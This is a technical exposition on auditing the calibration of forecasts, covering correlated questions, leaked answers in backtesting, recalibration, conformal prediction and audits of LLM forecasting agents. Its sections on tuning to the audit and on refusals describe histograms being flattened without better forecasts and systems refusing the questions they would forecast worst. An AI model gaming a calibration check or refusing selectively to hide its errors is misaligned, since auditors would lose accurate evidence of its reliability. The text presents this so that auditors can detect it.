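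A forecaster who always says two thirds looks perfectly calibrated and gets the best score when the hidden coin lands heads, which happens half of the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI system forecasting in September 2024 what would happen in 2025 could have benefited in the same way by assuming that a particular candidate would win the American presidential election. If many systems with different biases enter a benchmark, the top one may be there only because it guessed right about one event.

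Their example of a papal election shows the opposite problem. Suppose a question set has a separate question for each of 100 cardinals about whether he will become pope. If a forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance, exactly one of the 100 will be elected, whoever wins. That count can't vary, so a test that compares it with the stated 1% can never reject the forecast. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever an auditor turns the options of a multiple-choice question into separate yes-or-no statements.

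The proof by Diebold and colleagues that correct forecasts give independent PIT values covers only one-step-ahead forecasts. A system that predicts next month's car registrations makes such forecasts, because it sees each result before making the next one. But a system that answers 300 questions on the same day can't learn from any of the outcomes. Its PIT values can each be uniform without being independent, because a market crash the following week may push most of them towards the same end of the scale.

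### The design effect

Suppose a group contains $m$ questions, and the quantity the auditor is averaging has variance $\sigma^2$ on each question and correlation $r$ between any two. The variance of the group's total is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective number of questions*, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. With 300 questions in 30 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the set carries as much information as about 107 independent questions.

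If the hits and misses of 90% intervals have a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the standard deviation of the observed coverage rises from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. A test at the 5% level that ignores the grouping would then reject a calibrated system about 24% of the time.

Adding questions to existing groups soon helps very little, because each group counts as at most $1/r$ independent questions. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five per group, or 150 for 30 groups. Spreading the same 300 questions over 60 unrelated events instead of 30 would raise the effective number from 107 to 167. In the hidden-coin example, the correlation is 1/9, so even a million coins count as fewer than nine independent ones.

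Groups often differ in size. The exact design effect then comes from replacing $m$ with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of questions. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average group size if sizes vary little, or the largest one to be cautious. Neither works well if one election decides 100 questions and the other 200 are unrelated. At a correlation of 0.2, the average size gives a design effect of 1.1 and the largest gives 20.8. The exact method replaces $m$ with 34 and gives a design effect of 7.6, so the 300 questions carry as much information as about 39 independent ones.

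The correlation also depends on what the auditor tests. If two pulls are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, their squares have a correlation of 0.25, and the hits and misses of their 90% intervals have a correlation of about 0.16. With groups of ten, 300 questions would be equivalent to 55 independent questions for checking the mean pull, 92 for the mean squared pull and about 123 for coverage. Shared shocks therefore weaken checks for bias more than checks for overconfidence.

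The pull width can mislead when a single shock affects the whole set. If a calibrated system's pulls have a correlation of 0.5, the shock moves them all together and leaves a spread of only $\sqrt{1-0.5}\approx 0.71$ around their mean, so the system looks biased and underconfident. An overconfident system whose distributions should have been 1.41 times as wide would have a pull width of exactly 1.

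### Resampling whole groups

An auditor rarely knows the correlation, but can let the data supply it by resampling groups instead of questions:

1. Put questions that depend on the same event into one group.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the set, at random and with replacement, and keep all the questions in each group drawn.
3. Recalculate the coverage, pull width or other result.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

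If misses tend to occur together within a group, the results vary more from one draw to the next and the interval widens. For a simple average, the auditor can also use a formula for *clustered standard errors*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for AI benchmarks such as reading tests with several questions about one passage. The auditor adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions. If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation.

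Both methods need many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, so the 30 groups in the earlier example are too few for full confidence. It also reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that clustered standard errors fail on small sets, and gets better intervals from a Bayesian model in which each group's success rate varies around an overall rate.

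Choosing which questions to group together is harder than the arithmetic. Of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues list for the benchmark ForecastBench, 3,220 come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates. Grouping these by country would separate questions about the same war if it involves several countries. Some events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect nearly every question, so no grouping within one period can account for them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. The forecast dates have to change along with the resolution dates, so that the outcome of any one election is uncertain in only one period.

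In a regular series of forecasts, the dependence usually weakens as the time between forecasts grows. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, notes that earlier tests of rank histograms all assumed independent ranks. He shows that correlations between ranks decay quickly for a calibrated system, and uses this to build tests that account for them.

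### Several forecasts of one question

Suppose a system updates its forecasts for 25 questions every month for a year. The auditor then has 300 PIT values but only 25 outcomes. If equal amounts of news arrive each month and the system uses all of it, the pulls for the same question have an average correlation of about 0.68. The design effect is then about 8.5, so for checking the mean pull, the 300 values are only as informative as about 35 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to choose a horizon in advance and keep one forecast per question.

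The updates are still useful for the test of revisions mentioned earlier. For this test, Wilkinson and Ferro draw a random value from each new forecast and calculate its PIT value under the previous forecast. If the sequence is calibrated, these *synthetic PIT values* are uniform and independent. Only the final PIT value uses the real outcome, so the test mainly shows whether the system revises its forecasts coherently. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that a coherent sequence would probably still pass if the outcome were replaced with one from an unrelated question.

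One of their examples also shows that the revisions may reveal little about width. A forecaster believes that each month's news has a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. The forecast means move exactly as they should, so a test of the revisions to those means detects no problem. With twelve forecasts, the synthetic PIT values, converted to the normal scale, have a standard deviation of 0.97 for the first revision and 0.79 for the last, when both should be 1. The real outcome gives 0.5, so most of the evidence of underconfidence still comes from the outcomes.

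### Predictions from models fitted to the same data

*Leave-one-out* prediction lets a statistician test a model without collecting new data. The statistician removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, calculates the PIT value of the removed observation, and repeats this for every observation. Because each observation helps to predict all the others, the PIT values depend on one another.

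This makes ordinary tests reject too seldom. Take a model that estimates only the mean of $n$ numbers. The leave-one-out error for number $y_i$ is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,(y_i-\bar y),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of all the numbers. These errors always add up to zero. If the numbers happen to be high, the estimated mean is high as well, which removes the chance variation that the test allows for. A test of the mean pull could never reject the model.

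Tesso and Vehtari prove that the correlation between two PIT values shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and that the dependence is stronger for models that are complex relative to the data. They conclude that the dependence disappears in very large samples. This is true of each pair, but the number of pairs also grows with $n$, so their combined effect can persist. In the example, the mean error stays at zero however large $n$ is.

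To measure the effect, a correct model was fitted to each of 5,000 simulated datasets per setting. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected it.

| Test | 250 observations | 500 observations | 750 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| POT-C | 0.4% | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| PIET-C | 5.0% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

POT-C and PIET-C are two of their own tests. PIET-C first gives each PIT value $u$ its own p-value, $p = 2\min(u, 1-u)$, which is small when the outcome landed far out in either tail. It then averages the transformed values

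$$t = \tan\big((0.5-p)\pi\big)$$

and converts their average $T$ back into one p-value, $0.5-\arctan(T)/\pi$. For a calibrated model, each $t$ follows a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with extremely heavy tails. The average of independent standard Cauchy values has the same distribution as one of them, and so does the average of identical ones. In between, the far tail hardly changes, so the statistician doesn't need to know the correlations. Suppose one of 100 outcomes has a p-value of 0.0001, which corresponds to a pull of about 3.9. Its $t$ is about 3,183. If the others roughly cancel, the average is about 32 and the overall p-value is 0.01.

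POT-C sorts the PIT values and tests whether each one, from smallest to largest, is about where it should be if the estimates are calibrated. It can therefore detect faults anywhere on the scale. Tesso and Vehtari recommend it as the default, with PIET-C for the tails.

To measure power, they fitted a normal model to datasets with 50 groups of five observations, again with 5,000 simulations per setting. When the data had heavier tails than the model, PIET-C was far more powerful than its competitors, and both new tests clearly beat Anderson–Darling and Kolmogorov–Smirnov. When the data had lighter tails, the new tests' power fell to zero. For PIET-C, this happens because an outcome near the predicted median has a p-value near 1, which the formula converts to a very large negative $t$ that cancels evidence from elsewhere. These tests are therefore a poor choice for detecting underconfidence.

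An audit can test a model on outcomes it has already learned from. This can happen when a developer fits a statistical model to a system's past errors and checks the fit on the same questions. It doesn't happen when a language model forecasts unresolved events, because the model hasn't learned from their outcomes.

### One reference sample for many outcomes

Dependence can also come from the way an auditor calculates PIT values. For example, a bank might rank each day's profit or loss against the same 252 past values, about one trading year. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, shows that the usual tests are then wrong even if nothing has changed between the past and the present. If the reference sample contains too few large losses, it distorts every PIT value calculated from it.

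With $m$ outcomes and $n$ reference values, the cumulative plot varies by chance in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n}.$$

An ordinary test accounts only for the first term. In 2,000 simulations with 252 reference values, Lis found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic behaved almost exactly as if the auditor had compared two samples, each with its own random error. The formula implies that, with 300 outcomes, a nominal 5% test would reject a correct distribution about 75% of the time with 100 reference values, 31% with 300 and 7% with 3,000.

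Drawing a fresh sample for each outcome largely removes the problem. Each sample still has errors, but the errors are unrelated from one sample to the next, so they average out. In Lis's simulations, the spread of the resulting PIT values closely matched that of exact PIT values.

Rolling windows, which compare each outcome with the 252 values just before it, cause the opposite error. Each outcome becomes part of the reference sample for later ones, so the PIT values vary too little. When the number of outcomes was close to the length of the window, the test statistic was almost unrelated to the statistic computed from exact PIT values.

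An auditor who estimates a language model's distributions from repeated answers should draw new answers for each question and rank the actual outcome among them. Ten answers per question are enough for a valid test if the questions are independent. If many outcomes must share one sample, the auditor should use a two-sample test or make the sample at least ten times as large as the set of outcomes.

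### Leaked answers

Many audits use *backtesting*, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. If later information gets through, the forecasts move towards the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + wY,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and $w$ is the strength of the leak. The error shrinks by the factor $1-w$ and the Brier score by its square, so a leak of half strength already removes 75% of the penalty.

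Under the same model, a leak that moves the predicted means toward the true answers but leaves the stated standard deviations unchanged would shrink every pull and gather the PIT values in the middle of the histogram. A calibrated system would then look underconfident. More dangerously, an overconfident system could pass, because a leak of one-third strength would reduce a pull width from 1.5 to 1. If the leak also narrows the system's distributions, the histogram may look normal, and only the sharpness will look too good.

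Date-filtered searches often leak later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for material on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, and others showed recent headlines beside old articles. On 93 questions with leaking pages, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it was given clean pages and 0.108 when it was given strongly leaking ones.

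Stricter filters reduce leaks of later facts. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still contained later facts after filtering. But a system may read many results per question. If leaks were independent, a question with 50 results would have a 50% chance of including at least one leak, though not every later fact helps with the answer.

The model may also have seen the outcome in training. Auditors often check for this by comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. Four of five leading models failed a version of the check that used only questions resolved after their cutoffs, which they couldn't have memorised. They failed because models know more about the period near their cutoff. A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of memorisation, as is a comparison with a similar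 model whose training ended earlier. Asking only about events that haven't happened yet avoids the problem.

### Wrong, early and missing outcomes

Wrong resolutions usually make a system look overconfident. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. At that error rate, if the wrong outcomes were numbers far from the truth, they would fall in the outer bars of the PIT histogram, and a calibrated system's 90% intervals would cover only 85.5% of recorded outcomes. An auditor with about 390 questions would probably mistake this for a fault in the forecasts. With yes-or-no questions, a 5% error rate makes events with a 99% chance appear to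 happen only 94% of the time. An auditor should recheck the outcomes with the most extreme PIT values and a random sample of the rest, because correcting only the misses would favour the system.

Questions that enter the set only because they resolved early make the PIT histogram slope. In a dataset limited to questions resolved by January 2024, Paleka and colleagues found one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could be there only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and 10% in another had this problem. With yes-or-no questions, it makes events seem to happen more often than the system predicted. With questions about how long something will take, only the short times enter the set. If a system correctly predicts an exponential waiting time with a mean of 12 months and the audit takes place after six months, every PIT value will be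 below 0.4, and the system will seem to predict delays that are too long. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the auditor could have verified every possible answer by the audit date.

Missing questions can remove outcomes from one end of the histogram. Suppose a company closes early in the year. Someone who later writes questions from news articles probably won't ask about its autumn revenue, though that would have been a reasonable question before the closure. The question set then lacks the lowest outcomes, so forecasts that allowed for them look too pessimistic.

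Refusals are harder to interpret because the system determines which questions are missing. If it refuses the questions it would have forecast worst, both outer bars shrink and an overconfident system can look calibrated. Suppose a system answers 270 of 300 questions and its 90% intervals contain 243 outcomes. Its coverage is 90% on the answered questions, but over all 300 it could be anywhere from 81%, if none of the 30 missing intervals would have contained the outcome, to 91%, if all of them would have. The auditor should report this range along with the number of refusals.

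## Correcting forecasts after a failed check

A failed check often shows how to correct later forecasts. *Recalibration* means adjusting predictive distributions using the errors on earlier questions. The simplest methods change only a distribution's centre and width, while others reshape the whole distribution or build calibration into a model's training.

### Shifting and scaling

Suppose the pulls on past questions have mean $m$ and width $s$. If a new forecast has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected values are

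$$\mu' = \mu + m\sigma, \qquad \sigma' = s\sigma.$$

With $m=0.5$ and $s=1.5$, the car forecast of 10,000 registrations with a standard deviation of 1,000 becomes 10,500 with a standard deviation of 1,500. If all the questions use the same unit, the auditor can instead add the average raw error to each forecast.

Both corrections contain chance error. With 50 past questions and normally distributed pulls, the estimated width is typically off by about 10%. If the auditor corrects a system that was already calibrated, its 90% intervals could easily cover 86% or 93% of outcomes. A small fault is therefore not worth correcting until there are enough questions to measure it.

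Shifting the forecast distributions fixes a sloped PIT histogram, and scaling their width fixes a U-shaped or hump-shaped one. If only one edge of the histogram is too high, the shape of the distributions has to change.

### Passing forecasts through past PIT values

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a correction that can change the shape as well. Let $G(u)$ be the share of past PIT values at or below $u$. The corrected cumulative distribution function is

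$$\tilde F(y) = G(F(y)).$$

If only 80% of past outcomes fell below the system's 95% quantiles, the correction relabels each new 95% quantile as an 80% quantile.

Here are ten past PIT values that form a U, with three in the lowest tenth of the scale and three in the highest.

| Past PIT value | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
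| After correction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The central 80% interval of the original car forecast ran from 8,718 to 11,282. In the corrected forecast, the 10% quantile is the point where $F$ was 0.01, and the 90% quantile is the point where $F$ was 0.97. The interval now runs from 7,674 to 11,881, which is 64% wider.

The perfectly even corrected values in the table don't show that the correction works. The formula replaces each uncorrected PIT value with its rank divided by ten, so any ten different numbers would give the same result. The auditor has to test the correction on fresh questions. It would probably do badly in this example, because $G$ reaches 1 at 0.99, so the corrected forecast gives no probability to outcomes with an uncorrected PIT value above that. Even if the system's fault stays the same, the next uncorrected PIT value has a 1 in 11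 chance of exceeding all ten earlier ones.

With many past questions, $G$ approaches the true distribution of the PIT values. If that distribution is continuous, the corrected values are uniform for the same reason as the PIT values of a correct forecast. With a few hundred past questions, the error in $G$ still matters. The corrected PIT value of a new outcome is the rank of its original PIT value among the old ones, so the auditor needs a two-sample test, as with the shared reference samples that Lis studied.

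Kuleshov and colleagues measured calibration error by adding up the squared gaps between the cumulative plot and the diagonal. They used eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples and held back a quarter of the data for testing. The correction reduced the error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For linear regression, it reduced the error on six and slightly increased it on two.

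### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals with a coverage guarantee that holds for any number of past questions, provided there are enough to form an interval at all. The *split* version keeps the calibration questions separate from any data used to build the system. To get intervals that miss with probability at most $a$:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions with known outcomes, and leave the system unchanged from then on.
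2. Give each question a score for how badly the forecast missed, such as the size of its pull, $|y-\mu|/\sigma$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $k=\lceil(1-a)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
4. For each new question, state the interval from $\mu-q\sigma$ to $\mu+q\sigma$.

With 300 calibration questions and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 271st smallest score, because $0.9\times301=270.9$, which rounds up to 271. If $q$ is 2.4, the interval for the car forecast runs from 7,600 to 12,400.

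The guarantee comes from the same argument as the flat rank histogram. If the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among the old scores, it is at or below the $k$th smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-a$. The forecasts don't have to be normal distributions or even good, though bad forecasts will produce wide intervals.

A 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration questions. With 98, the required position is $0.99\times99=98.01$, which rounds up to 99, and there is no 99th score. The only interval with the guarantee is then infinitely wide. With 99 questions, $q$ is the largest score, so a single outlier sets the width of every later interval. (A 90% interval needs only nine questions.)

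The 99% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions and continuous scores, about 5% of calibration sets would produce intervals with true coverage below 97%.

The argument requires the old questions and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. It fails if the calibration questions come from a calm year and the new one comes from a financial crisis, or if the developer changes the model or the prompt between the old questions and the new one.

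The calibration questions must not be ones the model has learned from. Pion and Vazquez give an extreme case, a statistical model that passes exactly through its data. Its intervals at those points shrink to the known values, so they have 100% coverage at every level, but this can't be used to judge coverage at new points.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. If three quarters of the questions are about economics and have 97% coverage, the rest could have 69% coverage and overall coverage would still be 90%. Calibrating each topic separately would fix this, but each topic would then need its own 99 questions for a 99% interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves a guarantee for nearly every individual input, but only as the number of calibration examples approaches infinity and if the model's quantiles approach the true ones.

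Epstein and colleagues have applied conformal prediction to language models' estimates. Standard conformal methods give an interval at one chosen confidence level. Pion and Vazquez adapted a version that produces a whole distribution, but its cumulative function rises in steps, so they also offer a smooth alternative that fits a bell curve with adjustable tails to past errors.

### Correcting one part of the range

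The PIT map corrects only probabilistic calibration, so it can leave errors that cancel out over the whole question set. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the range of outcomes into intervals and correct each one separately. For each interval, they cut the forecast to that interval, rescale it so its total probability is one, and apply the PIT map using only the past outcomes that fell there. They then adjust the probability of each interval so that its average matches how often outcomes fell in it, and join the pieces.

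They tested this on forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020. Prices turn negative when generation exceeds demand, which happened in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. Each week they refitted the corrections to the previous 182 days of forecasts. They also tested a method from *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2021), designed for the stronger property of auto-calibration. The last column of the table gives the continuous ranked probability score. Lower is better in every column.

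| Correction | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| PIT map | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 2.78 |
| Separate intervals | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

The original forecasts had an almost flat histogram, so the PIT map had little to correct. It left the forecasts for negative prices as bad as before, and the typical negative price was still higher than predicted. Separate corrections reduced the error for negative prices by more than 90% but made the average score about 2% worse. In theory, auto-calibration would also have fixed the forecasts for negative prices, so the poor result in the third row means the method didn't achieve auto-calibration.

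The PIT map's weakness was even clearer on a protein dataset. It lowered a linear model's overall calibration error from 0.0176 to 0.0001, but lowered the average error within five intervals only from 0.445 to 0.328. Separate corrections lowered that average to 0.0006. However, the dataset has 45,730 examples, while an audit with 300 questions would have about 60 in each of five equally likely intervals and only about six in a region as rare as negative prices.

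### Training for calibration in the tail

A developer can also build the calibration check into training. Wessel and colleagues did this for UK wind speeds, counting speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. They normally trained each model to minimise the continuous ranked probability score. One variant added a penalty for tail miscalibration, and another added the threshold-weighted score, which puts extra weight on high winds. The table shows how much each variant improved on normal training when tested on later data. Negative numbers mean worse results.

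| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Simple formula | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative model | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

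The 187% increase exaggerates the deterioration because the simple formula's overall error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Still, the weighted score seems the better choice because it improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three models and barely worsened calibration elsewhere.

Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times with different random starting points. The copies had almost the same overall calibration and average score, but some were fairly well calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated there. An audit of one copy's tail may therefore not apply to a retrained copy, even if the two have the same overall calibration and average score.

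### Rewarding a language model's whole distribution

Language models can learn to predict numbers through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common reward is minus the squared error of each answer. The best strategy is to answer with the mean of the possible values every time, which removes the spread between answers.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead reward the set of answers as a whole. The model answers each training question $K=12$ times. If the answers are $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and the outcome is $y$, the set's reward is

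$$R = -\frac1K\sum_k|p_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_l|p_k-p_l|,$$

which is minus the continuous ranked probability score of the sampled distribution. The first term rewards closeness to the outcome and the second rewards spread. Each answer's own reward is $R$ for the full set minus $R$ without that answer.

For example, suppose the outcome is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Under squared error, 8 is the worst answer. Under the new reward, 4 and 8 each earn 0.36 and 3 earns only 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the outcome, while 3 adds little to 4. (The formula still slightly favours distributions that are too narrow. The double sum includes each answer's zero distance from itself, which shrinks the expected spread term by a factor of 11/12.)

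Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five tasks: predicting the running time of code, its memory use, and three properties of molecules. They adjusted the variance of every model's answers in the same way. After that, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 0.03 for their model, 0.15 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.42 for the squared-error reward.

Those figures describe the adjusted intervals. A rough check of the original answers is to divide the root-mean-square prediction error by the average standard deviation of the model's answers. The ratio should be near 1 for a calibrated model, unless the standard deviations vary greatly between questions.

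| Property | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Whole-distribution reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Hydration free energy | 8.7 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Lipophilicity | 3.7 | 14.7 | 6.1 |

By this measure, all three methods left the model severely overconfident before the adjustment, and the new reward was not always the best. Most of the final accuracy in coverage must therefore come from the adjustment. But rescaling works only if the original spread is somewhat informative. On the memory task, the model trained with squared error gave nearly identical answers. Their standard deviation averaged 0.002 bytes, while the average error was about 29,800 bytes. The new reward raised the standard deviation to 303 bytes. It also gave the best continuous ranked probability score on every task except running time, where fine-tuning did better, so it led on four of the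 five.

### Tuning to the audit

Developers who know that an auditor will look at the PIT histogram can flatten it without making the forecasts more informative. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) shows this with a model whose stated uncertainties were random numbers, unrelated to the true ones. After correction with the PIT map, the model had almost the same coverage results as one that had learned the true uncertainties.

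Training can produce the same result without intent to deceive. In a simulation, Wessel and colleagues looked for the best mixture of two imperfect forecasters. One was a variant of the unfocused forecaster, which has a flat histogram despite being wrong on every question. The mixture with the best logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule based on the density at the outcome, gave this forecaster a weight of 72%. As they increased a penalty for uneven PIT values, its weight rose towards 100%. The histogram became flat, but the average score worsened from 1.52 to 1.53.

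The usual advice is to report a proper score and conditional checks beside the histogram. Tuning to a proper score encourages better forecasts, but the score alone may do little to reveal a problem. The simulation had 100,000 outcomes, and an audit of 300 questions would probably miss a difference of 0.01.

Conditional checks can detect problems that the score misses. In the experiment with random uncertainties, grouping predictions by stated uncertainty and comparing that uncertainty with the actual errors easily distinguished the two models. Developers can tune to this check too if they know the groups, so the auditor should keep some groups undisclosed and use questions that resolve after the developer has finalized the correction. Reporting the score before and after correction also shows how much flattening the histogram worsened the score.

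## What audits of forecasting agents have found

A *forecasting agent* is a language model, often with search and other tools, that predicts unresolved quantities or events. Most audits of language models' numerical forecasts collect intervals and measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the answer. The main audits from 2025 and 2026 all found coverage below the intervals' stated confidence level. The shortfall varied greatly with the kind of question, and its cause was rarely clear from coverage alone.

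### News questions with a 90% target

In *QuantSightBench*, published in April 2026, Jeremy Qin and Maksym Andriushchenko tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models answered them in three settings: with the question alone, with added background information, and as agents that could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. Qin and Andriushchenko prompted the models for a lower end, a median and an upper end.

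The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals for eight of the models when they could search. The last column gives the range of true coverage compatible with each result, assuming 1,000 independent questions.

| Model | Coverage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 76.6–81.6% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 73.8–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 72.6–78.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 71.9–77.3% |
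| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 70.9–76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 65.1–70.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 59.7–65.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 58.5–64.5% |

The shortfall is too large to be due to chance. On 1,000 questions, a calibrated model would score about 900 hits, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 791. Even if the questions are not independent of each other, the gap would be statistically significant unless they carried no more information than about 29 independent ones. The ranking of the top few models is much less certain.

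Errors in the recorded answers could explain part of the gap. If 5% of them were wrong and far from the truth, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage on the remaining questions would be about 83%. But some questions were probably too easy, which would raise coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer from known facts, yet two of their three published examples seem to be of this kind. One asks for the annual climate finance that rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure settled in November 2024. The other asks for the death toll of a June 2025 plane crash. A well-informed agent should almost always get such questions right, so coverage on the uncertain ones may be lower than the table suggests.

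The number of answers is also unclear, because the more precise figure for GPT-5.4, 75.33%, is impossible with exactly 1,000 answers. If the model gave no usable answer to some hard questions, its coverage looks better than it should.

### Reasoning, searching and the wording of the prompt

Qin and Andriushchenko also varied how much reasoning four models did before answering, using the setting with background information but no search.

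| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | – |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Only the seven-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce between two separate sets of about 1,000 questions. The models answered the same questions each time, so comparing the answers question by question could detect smaller effects. By contrast, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, describes a study of prediction-market questions in which the reasoning versions of models had larger calibration errors.

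Search helped the weaker open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) more than the leading commercial ones. GPT-5.1's coverage was lower with search (74.6%) than at any reasoning level without it.

Coverage of 90% intervals fell from about 86% when an agent searched once to 65% when it searched five times. Agents may search more on harder questions, but a calibrated agent would widen its intervals on those questions and still cover 90%. The number of searches is available to the agent before it states an interval, so it can take that number into account. However, these figures pool all the models, so part of the decline could come from poorly calibrated models searching more often. Separate results for each model would show whether it does.

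Coverage also depended on whether the prompt specified a confidence level. Without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. This isn't evidence of worse calibration, because an interval without a stated level has no target coverage. But users who ask for "a range" will get one that misses the true value about a third of the time.

### Large misses and large numbers

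GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 on the benchmark's logarithmic interval score, which suggests that some of its misses were very large. If the upper ends of its intervals were typically 2.7 times the lower ends, which adds 1 to the score, the answers it missed would have to lie beyond the nearest end by a factor of about 3.6 on average. Mistakes about units are one possible cause. A forecast in thousands for an answer recorded in single units is off by a factor of 1,000, which adds about 138 points to the score for that question. One such mistake per 100 questions would add 1.4 to the average. Widening every interval would be a poor way to fix such mistakes.

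Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models are especially overconfident about large quantities. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers above 100,000, most were below 65% and several below 50%. But this comparison groups questions by the true answer, which creates the forecaster's dilemma described earlier. An answer is more likely to end up in the top group if it turned out higher than anyone could have predicted.

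A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the answers are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5, and a forecaster's errors in predicting them have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a factor of about three in the answer itself. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for a calibrated forecaster and for one whose intervals are equally overconfident on every question.

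| True answer | Calibrated | Overconfident (75% overall) |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 89% | 73% |
| About 300 | 92% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 87% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 63% |

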